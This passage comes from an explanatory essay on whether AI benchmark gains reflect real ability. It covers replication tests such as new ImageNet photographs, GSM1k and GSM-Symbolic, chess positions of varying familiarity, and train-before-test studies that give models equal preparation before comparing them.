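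So Popham may be right about what schools should teach even if Koretz is right about what the scores mean. A state could use a good exam to influence teaching and still need a second exam to find out whether it worked. Klein and colleagues recommend regular audits with outside tests, and suggest judging schools by separate exams that outsiders give to samples of pupils. Sampling and outside administrators would make cheating and narrow preparation harder. But schools judged by those exams would have a reason to prepare for them too, so the audits would still need a different test.

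## Checking AI benchmark gains on new questions and unpractised tasks

An evaluator can give a language model as many new tests as they care to write, because the model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon and answering them doesn't train it for the next test. The hard part is choosing a test that would expose the suspected fault. Suppose a model scores well on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and its developer says it is good at everyday reasoning with numbers.

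| Second test | Example | What a drop suggests, if the test is no harder | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same type | Freshly written word problems | The model remembers old questions, or its developer tuned it to them | Heavy practice on that type of question |
| Altered old questions | The same problem with other numbers or an irrelevant fact | The model relies on details that shouldn't matter | Practice on questions altered in the same way |
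| Different tasks that need the same ability | Finding the mistake in a household budget | The practice has not fully transferred | Weakness in parts of the ability that neither test covers |

Fresh questions of the ten types that the drilled learner practised, for example, would not reveal her weakness on the other 90.

A drop in score also shows very little if the second test is harder. An evaluator can check for this by giving both tests to people, or to models that can't have practised for the old one. Testing many models also helps, because a harder test should lower the scores of similar models by similar amounts, whereas narrow preparation should affect some much more than others.

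### Ten thousand new photographs

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs and adjusting their methods to do better on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this had inflated the scores. The best test would have used a random half of the original photographs, kept hidden for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set, so they repeated the original procedure. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking the labels. They also made a new test for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures.

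Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83 to 72 per cent. If years of tuning had caused this, the newest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less than the old ones. On ImageNet, the results lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

On this line, a model that scores 60 per cent on the old test scores 46.4 per cent on the new one, and a model that scores 80 per cent scores 68.6. A 20-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about 22 points on the new one. The models' ranking also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every score by the same amount without changing this pattern, but tuning can't have produced most of the progress.

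The researchers suspected that the new photographs were harder than the old ones. They had recorded the share of workers who accepted each photograph's label, and they used these shares to build three versions of the new test. All the photographs had correct labels, but average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the old test in the version meant to match it most closely, and 2 points higher in another.

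Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found what had gone wrong with the matching. They compare it to choosing coins. Suppose we have trick coins that always land heads and want to find matches for them in a pile of ordinary coins. We flip each ordinary coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time. Their records match the trick coins' records, but about half will land tails on the next flip. Similarly, only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so some photographs got a high acceptance rate by luck.

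When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the acceptance rate was 85 per cent for the old photographs and 81 per cent for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Most of the drop apparently came from the new test being harder. Anyone who matches new questions to old ones on a noisy measure of difficulty can make the same mistake.

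### New word problems for language models

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked difficulty more thoroughly. People working for the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Its answers are about as large as GSM8K's. Answer size can be measured exactly, so matching it avoids the problem with the photographs.

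The researchers paid people to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. The participants were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The affected models could still do a good deal of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 per cent but solved more than half of the new problems.

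Memorized questions explain only part of the drop in scores. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training, and the models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops. But there were clear exceptions, such as the Llemma models, which had seen a few of the questions in training and whose scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers had collected training data similar to GSM8K's questions, or had used benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model.

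"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" suggests that the strongest models had learned to reason well enough that seeing old questions made no difference. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score showed no sign of dropping on the new questions, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed the old questions from the training data for that model alone. The explanation is plausible, partly because a model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided can gain at most five points from remembering answers. But GSM1k contains the same type of question as GSM8K, so scores on it don't show how far the models' skill extends beyond school word problems.

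### Other numbers, longer questions and irrelevant facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered the old questions instead. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each in 50 times with different names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of their 25 models.

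| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The result for new names and numbers is weaker than it looks. A model that can really solve 87 per cent of such questions could easily score anywhere from 80 to 94 on a set of 100 by chance. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) allow for this variation in their criticism, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Most of the models did better on the original questions, but they all answered the same 100, so if the numbers in those questions were slightly easier,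 they would have helped every model.

Adding conditions makes a question harder for anyone. One original question asks for the cost of a phone call whose price per minute falls after ten minutes. The longest version adds a second price cut and a discount on large bills. Weaker models did far worse on such questions, but without results from people we can't say how large a drop to expect from the added difficulty.

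Adding irrelevant facts is a more revealing test, because the arithmetic stays the same. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant fact didn't help some models. A pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason might also subtract the small kiwis, so the test partly measures familiarity with the conventions of word problems. Using irrelevant numbers is still a serious weakness in a model meant for invoices or medical notes, which are full of them.

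Mirzadeh and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they suggest that these models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data and can't reason logically. The extra conditions barely affected o1-preview, for instance. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what later models can do.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested more recent models. Outsiders can't see what the models trained on, but they can look up how often strong players have reached a chess position. Common positions appear in many books and websites, so a model has probably seen them along with good replies. Pleiss and colleagues used these frequencies to build three sets of 500 positions.

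Each familiar position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers made the intermediate positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game, and discarded any that were in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. These boards don't look like real games, but the pieces move by the same rules.

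Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, or ten pawns. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves. GPT-5 appears twice because users can set how much it reasons before it answers.

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
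|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The GPT models' moves here are the ones they wrote as a start square and a target square, while the other two models' moves are in standard chess notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both notations.

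With little or no reasoning, models improved between generations mostly on familiar positions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71 per cent on familiar positions, 35 per cent on intermediate ones and 9 per cent on unfamiliar ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70, 11 and 6 per cent. Testing these models only on standard openings would have greatly overstated how much their chess had improved.

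The unfamiliar positions may also be harder. Even Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, had an average loss ranging from 4 to 54 across the three sets. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves, since the rules are equally simple in every position. They did not test people on their positions, but they cite an experiment in which both novice and expert players made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time when looking for checks on boards with unfamiliar symbols.

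This is a good argument, but positions in check complicate it. A player in check must deal with the attack on the king, so most of the usual moves become illegal. The player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the unfamiliar positions and only 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. Positions in check accounted for between 57 and 97 per cent of each model's illegal moves on the unfamiliar set. Without check, illegal moves were still more common on unfamiliar boards than on intermediate ones, but the difference was smaller. Claude's result also needs a correction, because 200 of its 500 answers on the unfamiliar set reached a length limit. Of the other 300, 54 per cent were illegal.

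Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from 838 to 287 on the unfamiliar set and from 56 to 9 on the familiar set. The improvement on unfamiliar positions is harder to reconcile with the idea that models only do well on what they have seen. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in about 1 per cent of unfamiliar positions without a check and in 22 per cent of those with one.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly helps models to use what they have memorised. They point out that the ratio of the loss on unfamiliar positions to the loss on familiar ones rose, but the absolute gap shrank from about 780 to 280. They also report that each 1,000 tokens (small pieces of text) of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5 per cent on familiar positions and by only 3.8 per cent on unfamiliar ones. This comparison would have favoured familiar positions almost whatever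 happened, because GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on the unfamiliar ones, so even perfect play there would have given a figure of only 5.9 per cent.

So the study gives good evidence that when a model answers quickly, its performance on familiar positions overstates its skill. It doesn't show that a model with time to reason can't apply the rules. Developers have also released stronger models since Pleiss and colleagues finished collecting their data in March 2026.

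### When scores fall but the order holds

Scores that are too high can still help a researcher choose between two training methods, because the researcher only needs to know which is better. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, uses the ImageNet retest to argue that a benchmark can be a good guide for research even when its scores can't certify that a model is ready for use. The new photographs showed that the original scores greatly overstated accuracy, but researchers deciding which methods to pursue would have chosen almost equally well with either test.

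This is a strong objection to distrusting every benchmark gain. Researchers competed on one public test for years, which should have made its scores meaningless, but the improvements were real and even slightly larger on the new photographs.

According to Koyejo, people still disagree about benchmarks because mistakes have different consequences for different users. A developer who follows a misleading score may waste a round of training, while a regulator who relies on one may let a system that isn't ready reach people who had no say in the decision. In interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025), academics generally found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

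A benchmark can also rank models in the wrong order. Koyejo warns that the ranking held in one kind of retest, on fresh and harder examples of the same task, and that it can change when developers have trained for the test to different degrees. The ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same set of training photographs, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own data. In the GSM-Symbolic results, a mathematics model called Mathstral-7B beat the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B by six points on the original 100 questions, but was 0.6 points behind when the names and numbers were changed. One such reversal could be chance, but we would expect it if Mathstral had received more training for GSM8K than Llama had.

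The ranking of models also becomes unreliable when most of them score near the top of the scale. Koyejo cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that found that nearly half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models.

### Why scores on many benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI's combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, relies on this pattern. The pattern is also some of the best evidence that benchmark gains reflect a wider ability. If training improved only the practised task, we might expect each model to be good at a few benchmarks and poor at the rest.

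But developers may also train for many benchmarks at once. To see why the correlations can't settle this, suppose a model's score on each benchmark is

S = G + E + U,

where G is its general ability, E is what it gains from its developer's practice on many benchmarks' tasks, and U is skill peculiar to that one benchmark. If these vary independently between models, and U varies equally on every benchmark, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

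(σG² + σE²) ÷ (σG² + σE² + σU²).

Suppose σU is 5. If σG is 10 and σE is 0, the correlation is 0.8, and the models differ mainly in general ability. The correlation is also 0.8 if σG is 0 and σE is 10, but then the models differ only in how much their developers practised. Averaging many benchmarks would not separate general ability (G) from practice (E).

A test that no developer has practised for would separate general ability (G) from practice (E), because E would not affect scores on it. If the models differ only in general ability, their scores on the new test will still have a correlation of 0.8 with their scores on each old one. If they differ only in practice, the correlation will be zero. If both vary equally (σG² and σE² of 50 each), it will be about 0.52. The new test must contain an unfamiliar type of task, because E would still affect scores on new questions of an old type.

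Evaluators could make this test stricter by using the index to predict each model's score in advance. If general ability explains the index, scores on a new benchmark should match the predictions as soon as it is released. If practice explains much of the index, scores should at first be lower than predicted, and models released after the benchmark becomes popular should close the gap unusually fast. The comparison should include models of similar size, so that size alone doesn't produce the correlation.

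Even if developers train for all the benchmarks in an index, its score may still be informative, because raising it requires fairly broad training on dozens of different kinds of task. A rise in a combined index is therefore better evidence of wide ability than the same rise on a single benchmark, as long as the benchmarks really differ.

### Whether reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers

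Developers produce reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. If this training also improves a model at unrelated tasks, then narrow training can produce broad gains.

Chess offers some evidence that reasoning skills transfer to tasks a model hasn't practised. Kolasani and colleagues (2025), whose work Pleiss and colleagues summarise, had more than 50 models play complete games against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models did clearly better than the others. GPT-5's improvement on randomly arranged boards is further evidence, since a developer has little reason to train a model on such positions. The skill that transfers may be fairly simple, such as checking each step before answering, but it is useful in many tasks.

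Neither result isolates the effect of mathematics training. Reasoning models are often newer than the models they beat, and their developers may have included chess or other games in the training. The GPT-5 comparison tests the same trained model with more and less reasoning, so it shows how much reasoning helps but not which training taught the model to reason.

Other results suggest that transfer has limits. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, had one of the largest drops on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have received information about correct solutions to GSM8K questions through the grading procedure. After Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems with one extra condition, it got slightly better at that kind of problem but worse at problems with two extra conditions. This was ordinary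 fine-tuning, which may transfer less well than reinforcement learning. Hwang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach language models chess, and all of their models stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what the models had learned about chess during pretraining. If they are right, reinforcement learning may mostly help a model use knowledge it already has, and practice in mathematics would help most in subjects that pretraining covered well.

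A direct test would start with several copies of one pretrained model. Some would get reinforcement learning only on mathematics, and others the same amount on simple tasks that require a correctly formatted answer but hardly any reasoning. The second group would show how much of any improvement came from better formatting. If the mathematics group then did better on science, planning and unfamiliar games, the practice would have transferred. That improvement, as a fraction of the gain in mathematics, would be an estimate of t, the transfer fraction in the earlier formula.

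## Giving every model the same preparation before comparing

An evaluator usually can't find out how much practice each developer gave a model for a particular benchmark, but can give every model so much of the same practice that the earlier differences stop mattering. This is called train-before-test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compare it to the response to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up too.

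The evaluator first collects training examples that resemble the benchmark's tasks but don't include its questions, then fine-tunes every model on those same examples before giving the test.

The preparation must include enough examples that further practice would no longer help. Learner C, who was better at the goal ability, overtook the well-prepared learner D only because she got as much preparation as he had. If a short course had instead raised both scores by ten points, she would have scored 70 and he 80, so the order would still have been wrong. A longer course puts her ahead only if he has little left to gain from it.

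Leaving the test's own questions out of the preparation matters just as much. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models fine-tuned on the public test data of HELM, a collection of benchmarks. One scored about 98 out of 100 on questions about stories, where the best large model, GPT-4o, scored 80. Another averaged 88 per cent on the tasks it had trained on and 5 per cent on a task left out of its training. If every model had this preparation, they would probably all score near 100, and the test would no longer distinguish good models from poor ones.

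### Newer and older models after the same fine-tuning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not separately fine-tuned. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. They were tested on the benchmark GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

Larger models trained on more text usually score higher, so a fair comparison has to account for compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining. A standard estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, so it used a similar amount, about 8.4 × 10²³.

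The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and C is the compute. Accuracy rises with compute only above a threshold c, where it rises steadily with the logarithm of compute at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute.

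They chose that date because developers began to report training on the test task in late 2023. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7, for example, put instruction data (examples of requests and answers) into pretraining. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the findings.

Even with five worked examples in every model's prompt, the newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, so a brief introduction to the task had not removed the difference. Some strength tests similarly need more than one familiarisation session.

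To prepare the models equally, the researchers fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The models went through each set three times. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning had helped the older models much more, often raising their scores by more than ten points from the level of guessing.

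The gap was not statistically significant, but it may not have been zero. In a longer version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) give a related estimate with a standard error of 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K. The newer models could therefore still have been nearly two points ahead on MMLU, or about six on GSM8K, without the study detecting it, although most of their original lead had gone.

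The fine-tuning also changed the ranking. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models seemed to do no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had similar scores for the same compute.

The method worked less well on some harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, the reasoning puzzles told as stories. But it shrank by only 19 per cent on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Both remaining leads were significant.

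The researchers suspect that the practice didn't resemble these tests closely enough. MMLU Pro offers ten possible answers, whereas most of the practice questions offered four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but the change didn't eliminate the lead, and the newer models may also have been somewhat better at hard problems.

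### Recreating the gap

If newer models lead because they have practised the test task, giving older models the same practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of the larger of the older models for one pass over the practice data and comparing them with the originals. They then fine-tuned both groups further to see whether this would remove the advantage they had created.

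They also tried changing the format of the questions. ARC, a science benchmark, and HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, normally use a cloze format, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and the evaluator checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to pick a letter. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

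| Comparison | Gap at first | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised and unpractised old models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Practised and unpractised old models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC in cloze format | 0.1 | not given |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
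| Newer and older models, HellaSwag in cloze format | 1.2 | not given |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below two points was significant. With practice, the old models improved on their original scores by slightly more than the newer models' lead over those scores. We would expect this if only some of the newer models had practised.

The ARC and HellaSwag results are the most revealing because the questions were the same in both formats. If the newer models had memorised them, they should have led in both, but they led only when they had to choose a letter. Converting MMLU to the cloze format also reduced their lead to 0.8 points. On this evidence, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know noticeably more. Removing leaked questions from the training data would not have corrected for this advantage.

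### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger models suddenly do. On MMLU, for example, models trained with little compute score about 25 per cent, the same as guessing among four options, and scores start to rise only above a certain amount of compute. Emergence worries people who want to forecast what larger models will do, because they see no sign of the coming change in small models' scores.

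As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models, they measured the amount of compute at which scores began to climb. It fell from about 1.3 × 10²² operations before any fine-tuning to about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much, after 64,000 practice examples. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also predicted scores better, explaining 95 per cent of the variation between models after fine-tuning, up from 63 per cent before.

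The choice of measure, an earlier explanation for the jump, can't fully account for it on MMLU. Accuracy can hide gradual improvement because it counts only whether each answer is right, so Schaeffer and colleagues recommended the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gives each answer. The jump on MMLU remained under the Brier score.

The small models seem to have had some of the knowledge but not the skill of answering in this format, like the learner who lost 15 points because the test was unfamiliar. The results for GSM8K were similar but harder to interpret, because training on thousands of mathematics problems may have taught the small models some mathematics.

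The latest of the 56 models dates from June 2024. Later studies have extended the method to more benchmarks and to models trained specifically for reasoning, but they too used fairly small models with public weights (the parameter values that make up a trained model).

### Whether benchmarks agree on which model is better

If benchmarks rank models differently because the models have had unequal practice, equal practice should bring the rankings closer together. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues (not the group that wrote GSM1k) tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's own training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

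The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two benchmarks order each pair of models. Tau is 1 if the benchmarks order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. Without the extra training, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs, ignoring ties. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

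A single underlying scale also accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores between models after they had the same preparation, up from 70 per cent before. Zhang and colleagues interpret this scale as the models' potential. Some apparently separate strengths in different subjects may have come from unequal preparation.

Much of the agreement may reflect model size, however, because the scale also follows pretraining compute and the largest models in the study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The range of sizes was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it can't alone explain why agreement rose. But agreement would also rise if fine-tuning taught every model the subjects it was weak in and left size as the main difference between them.

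To check whether fine-tuning had produced an artificial ranking, the researchers measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models were released. The base models' ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings after it (average tau of 0.78), so the benchmark rankings reflect something the models already had. This doesn't show whether the differences that disappeared were only differences in preparation, because larger models usually predict text better too.

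The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. The researchers left out five because more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, and another because its original ranking of the models conflicted with almost all the others. Most of the remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so the results are weaker evidence about long tasks such as writing software.

### Preparing reasoning models with one labelled example

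Train-before-test needs suitable practice data, which many benchmarks don't provide. Even when such data exist, the choice of dataset can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could easily mistake a gap that large for a difference between models.

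One proposed method needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model attempts that question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts. This teaches the model what the task is and how to present an answer.

In the second stage, the model practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and the training rewards attempts that match the most common answer. If 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, the training treats 12 as correct. This works when the model's most common answer is usually right, but it can go badly wrong otherwise. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a medical benchmark, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 per cent of its answers.

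Changing the single example altered the MATH500 score by less than one point, compared with 16 points for changing the dataset. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the examples all came from the benchmark itself while the four datasets came from different sources.

Wang and Heckel split MATH500 in half because practising on the test's own questions looks like contamination, even without the answers. They trained several models on 250 questions and tested them on the other 250. The models did almost equally well on both halves. So the practice helped with more than the questions used in training, but the experiment didn't test whether it would help with other kinds of mathematics.

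The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that various research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After every model went through the two stages, that lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

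A small Llama model had a published score of 0.6 per cent on MATH500, compared with 50.0 per cent for a fine-tuned version. After the two stages, the original model scored 40.5 per cent and the fine-tuned version scored 46.3 per cent. The original model made this gain with one labelled example, so it must already have had some mathematical ability that the first test did not detect. But the published scores came from other researchers' papers, and part of the original gap may be due to differences in how they ran the test. Such differences could also explain why the fine-tuned version scored lower after the extra training.

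DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage. Its developers had trained it on the reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can improve reasoning in a way that lasts.

### Whether the extra training erases real differences

Suppose one pupil has learned fractions and another hasn't. If a teacher gives both a thorough course on fractions and then tests them, they may get the same mark, but this doesn't show that they were equally good before the course. Train-before-test can likewise hide an earlier difference between models if the practice data teach the goal ability.

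For MMLU, this is unlikely to be a serious problem. Wang and Heckel point out that its practice data consist largely of reading-comprehension questions, which would teach a model little of the law or chemistry that MMLU tests. Newer models also had no significant lead in the cloze results, which involved no extra training. The practice mostly taught models the answer format.

The GSM8K result is weaker evidence. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems is closer to Koretz's lesson on the 40 words, because solving problems is one of the main ways to learn mathematics. If newer models had already learned from similar problems, they may really have been better at school mathematics before the older ones caught up. The experiment still shows that their lead didn't depend on a deeper improvement in pretraining, since a relatively small amount of practice removed it.

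The same doubt applies to the reasoning models. Many of the fine-tuned versions got their advantage from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the two-stage method is the same kind of training. It may therefore have given the base model the same improvement, whether we call it familiarity or reasoning. But the second stage gives the model no answers from outside, so it mostly makes the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, which favours Wang and Heckel's interpretation. This consistency still matters to anyone who needs the right answer on the first attempt.

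Fine-tuning can also hide a difference by damaging the better model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, got worse after fine-tuning at the usual learning rate (how far each training step changes the parameters), so they lowered it for those models. They also deliberately favoured the newer models in a separate check by giving each one the learning rate that produced its highest MMLU score. The gap between newer and older models remained about half a point.

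Some differences between models remain after equal preparation. Models with more compute still scored much higher after fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead, and newer models kept some of their lead on the hardest mathematics problems. A remaining difference is therefore fairly good evidence that the models differ in more than preparation. It is harder to interpret a difference that disappears, because the practice may have taught the models the subject or only the format.

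### Potential and performance without preparation

Even a fair comparison doesn't show that a score measures the goal ability, since equal preparation can leave every score too high, as it did for C and D. The agreement that Zhang and colleagues found is similarly limited, because each model had practised for each benchmark before taking it. The rankings therefore show which models do best after practice, but not which would cope with a task they had never practised.

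Whether to give models the same preparation before comparing them depends on how the chosen model will be used. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records needs to know which one will be best after fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of choice. Someone who will use a model exactly as released needs the ordinary score, because it reflects any preparation the developer has already done.

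In the medical benchmark, models had to diagnose patients from their histories, examinations and test results. The small model Gemma-3-1B got 21.9 per cent right as released and 42.3 per cent after the two-stage preparation. Two of the Qwen3 models roughly matched the accuracy of human doctors after preparation, but a clinic using them without it would not get those results. This version of the benchmark also gives the model all the information at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

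The method is also slow. On GSM8K, testing one very small model took 19 minutes, and fine-tuning it on the mathematics problems took about ten hours. The two-stage method took a little under two hours before the test. It isn't well suited to programming, since two correct programs can look very different and voting is a poor way to tell which is right.

Above all, the evaluator has to be able to train the models. Some commercial providers don't easily allow this, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they should. Until they do, an evaluator comparing their models has to look for tasks that none of the developers has prepared for.

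## Testing with unfamiliar tasks

For decades, many AI researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence. Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play it, wrote in 1950 that people generally believe chess requires thinking. He argued that if a machine could play well, people would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they meant by "thinking". In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence".

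IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching. Such a program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, as far ahead as time allows. It scores each resulting position and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. A player has about 38 legal moves per turn and a typical master game lasts 84 turns, which allows more than 10¹³⁰ possible games. That is too many to search, but Deep Blue could beat Kasparov by looking only part of the way ahead.

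Deep Blue's method had little use outside similar board games. Ensmenger (2011) argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that computer chess tournaments drew researchers towards fast searching and away from methods with wider uses.

A person's skill at chess is better evidence of wider ability than the skill of a chess computer like Deep Blue. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using a general ability to learn that she could also have applied to many other things. Deep Blue's engineers supplied its method, so its victory over Garry Kasparov was evidence of their ability to solve new problems.

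Chollet goes a little too far when he says we can safely assume a strong human player is intelligent. Long practice can produce extraordinary skill in someone of ordinary ability, as it did for Faloon. To judge how well people or machines learn, we need to know how much they practised.

This argument can look like changing the standard after a machine has met it. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the critics are right about the program, because the intelligence was in the work of creating it. This is fair, but critics who use this reply should say in advance what result would change their minds.

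### Two ways to buy a skill

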